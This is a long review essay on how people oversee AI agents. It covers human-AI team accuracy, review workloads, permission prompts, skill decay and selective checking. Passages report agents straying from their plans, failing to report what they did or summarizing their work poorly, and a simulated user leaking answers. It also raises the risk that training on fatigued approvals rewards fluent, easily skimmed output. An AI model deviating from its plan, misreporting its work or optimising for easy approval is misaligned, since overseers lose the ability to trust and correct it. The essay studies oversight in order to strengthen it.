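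People judged the agent's work best when they compared sources, for example by checking the prompt against the output. Those who did this were right 17 out of 23 times, compared with 4 out of 8 for those who looked at both the output and the graph without comparing them, 1 out of 10 for those who looked only at the output, and 0 out of 2 for those who looked only at the graph. Participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have been both more likely to compare sources and better at finding errors anyway.

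Every run in this experiment contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. We therefore can't tell whether the graph helped people recognise errors or made them more suspicious of all results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues avoided this problem in their third study by making half of the answers correct.

The graph may have succeeded where the flowchart did poorly because the two tests differed. Wu and colleagues compared a detailed, interactive graph with a chat window that showed little of the process, so some of the gain may have come from the extra detail rather than the diagram. People using the flowchart always had the full trace too, and they were checking answers to research questions, which can contain a wrong fact even when the procedure looks right.

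Both kinds of error could occur in the aquarium question. If the agent never looked up the youth price, a graph could show that the price isn't linked to any ticket page, and the parent would know to check it. If the agent read Tuesday's prices from the correct page, the graph would look complete. To catch the mistake, the parent would have to open the step, see the date and remember that the family can only go on Saturdays.

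## Does sharing control make the finished work better?

People can like a way of controlling an agent without getting better work from it. Researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat window but no more useful. AMBIPOM's advanced tools made plans easier to edit but did not improve them, and most people who oversaw the aquarium task got a wrong figure. Testing whether sharing control improves the finished work requires grading that work and comparing it with work done without shared control.

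### Better than what?

"Otherwise" can mean the agent working alone, the person working alone, or whichever of them does better. Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show how much the choice matters. In both, people classified items with advice from an AI system that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
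| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's advice raised people's accuracy on the hotel reviews by 14 points, but they would have done better by accepting all of it. On the birds, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

Comparing a human-agent team with the agent alone shows whether the person's involvement is worth their time. Comparing it with the person alone shows whether the agent is worth using, which is the main question when the law or safety requires a person to stay in charge. Comparing it with the better of the two shows whether working together gets a better result than either could alone. Few studies of agents make all three comparisons. In the CowPilot test, which did, the team beat both the agent alone and the person alone, but the people were the tool's own researchers.

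### What 106 earlier experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people, AI and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as showing that teams do worse than either party alone.

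The average hides large differences:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better party (g) |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The task was to choose between options | −0.27 |
| The task was to create something, such as text | 0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, so they could overrule the AI even when its judgment was better.

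In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. A parent working with an agent can instead choose the day and leave the search to the agent. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but far too uncertain to show whether dividing the task helps.

People may also have had too little chance to learn in these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same papers and found that participants learned the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74. Compared with the better party, combinations averaged 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure clearly differs from zero, and none of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback. Still, the pattern is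 consistent with the finding that programmers fixed more silent defects after learning how their first three programs had done.

People and AI can also work separately and combine their answers afterwards. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because doctors and AI models made different mistakes. A parent could do the same by working out the saving by hand and comparing it with the agent's figure, but then the agent wouldn't have spared them any work.

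### A simulated user for Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues compared Magentic-UI with and without a user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions with short answers. Magentic-UI's agents ran on GPT-4o, and another language model played the user. It commented on plans, helped when the agents asked, and supplied an answer if they didn't produce one.

| User | Correct answers |
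|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| A stronger model (o4-mini) | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o with extra information about each question | 51.9% |

The extra information was a person's written solution, which often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user to give only indirect guidance, but it still revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks in which Magentic-UI gave the final answer. In another 18% of tasks, the simulated user gave the final answer.

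The rise from 30.3% to 51.9% is a gain of 35 questions. The user answered about 29 questions itself and revealed the answers to perhaps eight more. In the worst case, where all those answers were right and the agents would have missed every one of those questions alone, they would account for the entire gain. The guidance probably did some good, but we can't tell how much from this experiment. Mozannar and colleagues argue that real people could help even more because they don't have to wait for the agents to ask, but real users rarely have a worked solution in front of them.

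The stronger model had no such solution, and the agents asked it for help in only 4.3% of tasks, or about seven. They answered 20 more questions correctly with it, so most of the gain must have come from its comments on plans, answers it supplied itself, or chance differences between runs. When the agents ran on o4-mini with no user, they scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate test questions. Upgrading the agents may have helped as much as giving them a smarter supervisor, though the two results come from different sets of questions.

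The tests date from April and May 2025. By July, the best unattended system on GAIA's leaderboard scored 80% on the test questions, so the scores themselves are out of date.

### Real users in Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) let a person and an agent work in a shared workspace on three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper, and analysing tables of data. Either could act or send a message at any time. The study compared their results with those of an agent working alone, but not those of a person working alone.

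They first used simulated users with hidden preferences or knowledge. The best kind of collaborative agent produced better work than an unattended one, but this covers only the tasks it finished within 30 steps. Multiplying the share of tasks finished by their average quality counts unfinished tasks as zero. For the agents running on GPT-4o, this gives:

| Task | Finished: alone → with user | Quality: alone → with user | Quality over all tasks |
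|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 87% → 74% | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| Related work | 96% → 97% | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 99% → 89% | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.39 |

By this measure, the simulated users helped clearly only with the related-work sections.

In 150 sessions with 99 real people, every team finished. Users preferred the team's result to the unattended agent's in 86% of trip plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. With 50 sessions per task, the true rates could be ten points or more higher or lower, but even the rate for related-work sections is probably above half.

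These win rates don't show whether the work was more accurate or suited the user better. The unattended agent worked only from the first request, while the collaborative one could ask which attractions the person wanted to see. In the data analysis, people mostly asked further questions and left the code to the agent, so their reports could cover more of what interested them even if no calculation was more accurate.

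Many sessions also had problems that the win rates don't show. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real users, such as an agent not reporting what it was doing or poorly summarizing its work. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the user had already answered. Satisfaction was lowest for the related-work sections, at 3.1 out of 5, because users often knew exactly what they wanted and had to spell it out step by step. The agents ran on 2024 models, and newer ones may communicate better.

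### Comparisons from 2026

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) used the same workspace for 38 archaeology questions, with a newer model, DeepSeek V3.2, playing both the agent and the people. The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 alone, 0.69 or 0.68 with one simulated colleague, and 0.63 with two.

In one session, the colleague asked for broader evidence about when copper use first peaked. The agent did not have to act on the request, and it answered the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th. The researchers then had teams agree in advance who knew what and who had to approve which actions. Teams of three rose to 0.76, well above 0.63, but their lead over the agent alone is small enough to be chance. The simulated colleagues also had different instructions from the agent but no extra knowledge, so the experiment is a better test of how teams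 organise themselves than of what a real expert would add.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) varied how often a person stepped in while an agent system wrote machine-learning papers on ten topics. When two versions had a person step in at the same stage, both received the same input. A paper needed at least 5 out of 10 to be accepted.

| When the person steps in | Valid papers | Average score of valid papers | Accepted |
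|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| The end of each phase | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Six important decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

The early input helped make experiments feasible, in one case by cutting a design from 240 combinations of settings to 60. The late input kept claims in line with the results. Together they seem to have helped more than either did alone.

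It's less clear why stepping in at every stage was worse than stepping in at six. *AutoResearchClaw* attributes this to noise from approvals at unimportant stages. But the version with approval at every stage also covered the six important decisions, so a loss of two points is surprising, and with no more than ten papers per version, chance may explain part of it. A larger test of the experiments alone, on 25 topics, found a smaller benefit. The score was 0.65 out of 1 with input at the important decisions and 0.60 without any input.

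Extra attempts didn't replace the person's input. When the system worked alone three times on each topic and kept the best draft, only three of the ten papers reached a score of 5.

Human input may matter most when an agent gets stuck. In *PaperClaw* (2026), another system for writing papers, unattended and guided runs both scored 7 out of 10, while an unattended run that stalled before producing results scored 3. *PaperClaw* concludes that human input mainly improves the weakest runs. That's plausible, but the runs covered different topics, and the stalled run's low score doesn't show that a person could have improved it.

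The agent also has to be able to use human help. *HAS-Bench* (2026) ran the same tasks in six domains with and without human participation. Most of the capable agents did better with human participation, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, completed 0.2 percentage points fewer tasks. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), either the agent or the person could have the shorter route to a goal. The most capable models mostly moved on their own when their route was at least as short as the person's, and involved the person much more often when it was longer. More capable agents may therefore need help less often and use it better when they do.

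Some comparisons can't isolate the person's contribution. In *GUIDE* (2026), a system for updating clinical guidelines let in many more irrelevant studies when it ran without its human expert. But that version also lacked the AI reviewer, which may have done much of the filtering.

In paid work, an agent may save time without changing quality. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that introducing agents made service faster overall but did not significantly change quality.

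### How much work do people have to review?

An organisation that doesn't need the best possible result from every case may want to know how much human work it needs to reach an acceptable standard. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the share of cases that people must review for the whole system to reach a chosen reliability.

They tested 16 agents on 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level. The system accepted answers above a certain confidence and sent the rest to a person. Its reliability is

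R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers it accepts without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right. Chatrath and colleagues chose the confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to show with 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 76%.

Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 72.8%. To qualify, Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6% of cases, and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. The difference lies in how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Of the answers accepted without review, about 84% of Sonnet 5's were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives

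0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.856.

If the system had picked the same number of cases for review at random, its reliability would have been only about 78%.

The exact gap between the two models deserves some caution, because a model that reports only a few confidence levels offers only a few possible thresholds and may need far more review than the target requires. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were right, yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's.

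The bigger weakness is h, the share of reviewed cases that people get right, because nobody reviewed the cases and the 90% is an assumption. Sonnet 5 still qualifies if h is at least 68%, but these are the cases it was least sure of, and it probably got only about 46% of them right itself. A reviewer who corrected half of its mistakes and introduced none would get about 73% right, which is enough. One who corrected 39%, the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects, would get about 67% right, just below the threshold.

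If people do get 90% right, sending them every case would be more reliable than sharing the work. But sharing lets seven cases in ten be handled without human help. A hospital might reasonably accept lower reliability in exchange for less human work on a routine audit, but not on a diagnosis.

### Do people still make the work more correct?

A person's involvement can correct mistakes, but it can also introduce them. If the agent is right with probability A, and the person corrects a share d of its wrong results and spoils a share f of its right ones, accuracy changes by

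(1 − A) × d − A × f.

Suppose the person corrects half of the agent's mistakes. If the agent is right 75% of the time, these corrections raise accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and the person would have to spoil one in six right results to cancel the gain. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the gain is only 2.5 points, and spoiling one right result in 38 cancels it. People can easily spoil more than that, as some did when they edited a correct plan for setting alarms. This helps explain why human-AI combinations in the meta-analysis tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person.

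Epoch AI's tests showed that agents still make enough mistakes for good reviewers to be useful. But the reviewer doesn't always have to be a person. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record already contained evidence that contradicted the error, and a second model could have found it.

A second model can't find facts that only the user knows. When the parent says that the family can only go on Saturdays, this determines which figure is correct, even though it may look like just a preference. Benchmarks with one right answer for everyone leave out this contribution, while Collaborative Gym's win rates include it but don't measure it separately. None of these studies compares the strongest agents of late 2026 with and without real users, so it is unknown how much people still improve the correctness of these agents' work.

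People don't need to know more than the agent to make some contributions, such as authorising its actions. *HAS-Bench* includes 35 tasks with protected actions that require a person's authorisation, and counts a run as safe only if the agent takes none of them without approval. The agent can't give itself that approval, however accurate it is. For example, even if it chooses the right aquarium passes for a family, it still needs their permission to spend their money.

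## How do people supervise agents in everyday work?

In an experiment, the researchers decide what people check and how long they have. At work, people choose for themselves how closely to supervise an agent, usually with other jobs waiting. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers how they do it. Twelve used agents daily, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. They described oversight at four stages:

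| Stage | What developers do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Ban certain commands and maintain a file of standing instructions | Some feel they have little control even so |
| Planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts, and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves | They can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
| During the run | Glance at the log, and get suspicious if the agent takes unusually long | Corrections don't always work, so some people stop the agent and start again |
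| Afterwards | Read the changes and run tests | They didn't write the code, and after each fix they may have to read it all again |

The interviewees rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and people who now leave agents running for hours may behave differently.

How much developers checked the agent's work depended on the project. One developer approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

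### Four shortcuts for reviewing

Nobody can read everything an agent produces, so the developers used shortcuts. Several judged the work by its plan and ignored the intermediate steps. This is safe only if the agent follows the plan, which agents often failed to do in tests by Oota and colleagues.

Many people relied on test results. One developer suggested that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they wouldn't need to look at the code at all. But an agent that misunderstands the request can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

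Others skimmed. One read the agent's reasoning and its summary of the changes, and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said". Reading the agent's account can reveal a contradiction, but not a step the agent left out.

Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they lacked expertise in the task. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is good evidence when the agents make unrelated mistakes, but if both assume that the aquarium family will visit on a weekday, they will agree on the wrong figure.

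Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They interviewed developers but didn't measure outcomes, so their study can't show how many errors developers miss when they use each shortcut.

### How much agents do between check-ins

Many organisations limit how much their agents do without human involvement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build and run agents, found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. For 74%, the developers rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Only 38.7% of the teams with deployed agents had compared them with an alternative, so many teams don't know whether another method would do better. A Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology professionals, reported in June 2026, found that most of their organisations still limited what agents could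 do alone (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*).

Coding agents worked in bursts of a similar length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions after each one, though sometimes more than 100. A model that classified the decisions in each session attributed to the user about 70% of the planning decisions, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

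### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New Claude Code users fully automated approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of work steps to 9%.

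Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since users who approve each action can refuse a bad one and have less need to interrupt. But the people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, or they may give it harder tasks that need more correction. The figures also don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

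Knowing the subject seems to help more than knowing how to program. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, a model rated how well each user understood the task and checked for verified success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or better did so in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached it 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Software professionals did only slightly better than people in other occupations (30% versus 26%).

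These comparisons account for the type and value of the work. But the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may look more knowledgeable because their sessions are going well.

### Teaching an agent what to do alone

People also supervise less as they teach an agent their preferences. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an agent that organises university seminars by email. Ten people used it for an hour on each of two consecutive days to match four speakers with four dates. Language models played the speakers, so there was no risk of offending real professors.

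Participants taught the system three kinds of thing:

- **Policies** are written rules, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered emails.
- **Email templates** preserve the user's greetings, phrasing and tone.
- **Stop hooks** make the agent pause and ask. In one example, a speaker wants to present over Zoom, which no policy covers. The organiser allows it, and the system saves the decision for the next speaker who asks.

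On a seven-point scale, participants' comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. Their comfort with letting it send them as well rose from about 3 to only 4.3. Participants also wanted to handle unusual cases themselves, and they became no more willing to let the agent send clarification emails on its own. One explained that these emails usually fall outside the plan. To write a good clarification email, the agent has to notice what is unclear and work out what to ask, and agents also struggle with this when they need to question their own users.

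These ratings show growing trust, but the study didn't test whether that trust was justified. One participant had started to skim everything the system didn't flag because it "flags when it doesn't know". In a separate test, the system correctly classified whether a reply needed the organiser's attention in 93 of 100 scenarios. That is good, but somebody who reads only the flagged replies won't see those it wrongly treats as routine.

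Two organisers then used DoubleAgents for three real events, over periods of four to twelve days. They had practised with simulations of their invitees, but the real invitees still behaved in ways that required new policies. The organisers kept the right to approve every action throughout.

### One person, several agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of people who use Codex run three or more agents at once at some point each week. One engineer in Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when necessary. An agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. He still reviews any comments the agent writes on colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at another company checks each action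 by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic presumably chose satisfied customers for these stories, yet even these two engineers don't leave everything to the agent.

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how long each works alone (r) and how much attention it then needs (s). If the person does nothing else, the most they can keep busy is

n = (r + s) / s.

If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise five agents without keeping any of them waiting. With ten, the person needs 50 minutes to attend to them all, and each agent spends 25 of those minutes waiting.

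According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If an agent's working time between interruptions rises from 20 minutes to 180 and the user still needs only five minutes to check the result, one person could supervise 37 agents instead of five. But if checking also takes nine times as long, one person could still supervise only five. Removing permission prompts lets people run more agents only if they spend less time reviewing each hour of agent work.

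Anthropic has seen this bottleneck among its own staff. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, describes the 80% as the share of an interactive session that the agent spends idle, which is a different measure. Waiting isn't necessarily harmful, since an idle agent makes no mistakes and the person may be doing something more useful. The danger is that people will be tempted to check faster when several agents are waiting for them.

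### When code arrives faster than people can review it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to use AI to double their output, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. Output approached the target after ten months. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

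The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers reviewed more pull requests than people did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comments.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. So the company doubled its output without a visible drop in quality, and some of the silent approvals may mean only that an automated reviewer had already found the problems. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault, and with twice as many changes, a flat rate still means roughly twice as many reversals.

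Other companies seem to have responded differently. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed work at 718 firms and found that after coding agents arrived, reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. The gains in coding productivity didn't fully turn into more finished software. Reviewers there apparently kept checking and let the queue grow, while reviewers at the first company kept up by checking less or leaving it to machines.

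A few firms have gone further and ruled out human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction to the agents at StrongDM, a software company: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The developers in that study more often used AI to help with reviews, for example to explain a change or show them where to look first.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

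Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that oversight will deteriorate further because "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's user has two jobs, getting their own work done and checking the agent's, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can examine it.
2. People under this kind of load fall back on quick judgments and approve whatever looks reasonable.
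3. Because the agent does the work, they get less practice in the skills they need to check it.
4. Developers may train new models on users' approvals. If tired users approve anything fluent, training rewards confident, easily skimmed output, and checking becomes harder still.

Bainbridge had already described the third step in industrial plants. The fourth is new, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk but give no evidence that it has happened.

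They want developers and employers to design for the overseer's attention as seriously as for the agent's abilities:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users write down their own answer before seeing the agent's |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the related changes together |
| Monitoring the overseer | The employer plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
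| Practice | People regularly do the task without AI |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks, rotate and share long shifts |
| Roles and incentives | The reviewer gains nothing by approving and has no output target |

The last remedy would rule out targets like doubling the number of merged pull requests, at least for the people who review them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that other remedies have drawbacks. Users may dislike friction, and an employer could use data on missed errors to judge staff. The researchers recommend combining several remedies but haven't tested the combination.

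### How strong is the evidence that skills fade?

The most direct evidence they cite is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The drop is worrying, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of it. The doctors were also using AI as an aid during their own examinations, which differs from supervising an agent that does the whole job.

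The other evidence is weaker. One study found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. That suggests they were doing less of the mental work at the time, but it doesn't show they had become worse at judging an essay. Mitchell and colleagues also cite personal accounts from a blog, a newsletter and Reddit. Such accounts can help researchers decide what to study, but they can't show how common the problem is.

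They also cite the developer interview study, which Passi co-wrote. Developers in that study took shortcuts and felt distant from code they hadn't written. Neither necessarily means they had lost skill. An excellent programmer may not know how a particular program works because they didn't write it. The developer who shipped the Go feature had no Go skills to lose. Because the researchers interviewed each person only once, they couldn't tell whether anyone's judgment had declined.

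Fatigue is another problem, separate from forgotten skills, which take practice to recover. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but a break might fix that.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over time. Researchers could test that by having some people supervise agents for several months while others do the same work by hand, then having both groups look for the same errors without help.

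Part of the case for protecting skills holds even if experts lose none of theirs by delegating. In Anthropic's sessions, people who understood the task got better results and recovered from trouble more often. If that understanding comes from doing the work, beginners who delegate everything may never acquire it.

### Is it reasonable to check only the exceptions?

Mitchell and colleagues see danger in people becoming passive supervisors. Another view is that attention is limited, so experienced users are right to let routine work through and focus on the cases that need it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. In the study, people with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check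 every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades and on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to misjudge. These findings are participants' impressions, though, and don't show that people caught more errors.

How well selective checking works depends on how well the selection finds errors. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 40 changes, eight of them faulty, and that a 90-second check catches 20% of faults while a six-minute check catches 60%. Checking all 40 changes for 90 seconds each catches 1.6 faults on average. Checking ten changes for six minutes each catches three on average if five of the ten are faulty. If the reviewer picks the ten at random, they include two faulty changes on average, and the reviewer catches 1.2. Selective checking catches more faults than checking everything only if the selected quarter of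 the changes contains more than a third of the faults.

Current agents don't make supervision easy. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, and something flagged a problem in only 31% of them, so a person who waited for a warning would usually not have received one. A monitor that made better use of the record of each run could raise more warnings.

Mitchell and colleagues don't ask people to check everything either. They call expert attention a scarce resource and want agents to be able to act without approval within clear limits. The disagreement is about how to handle routine work. If nobody looks at it, reviewers lose practice and never learn what the warnings miss. Checking a small random sample would help with both. If a reviewer examines 20 unflagged changes and finds serious faults in three, the warnings aren't good enough to rely on.
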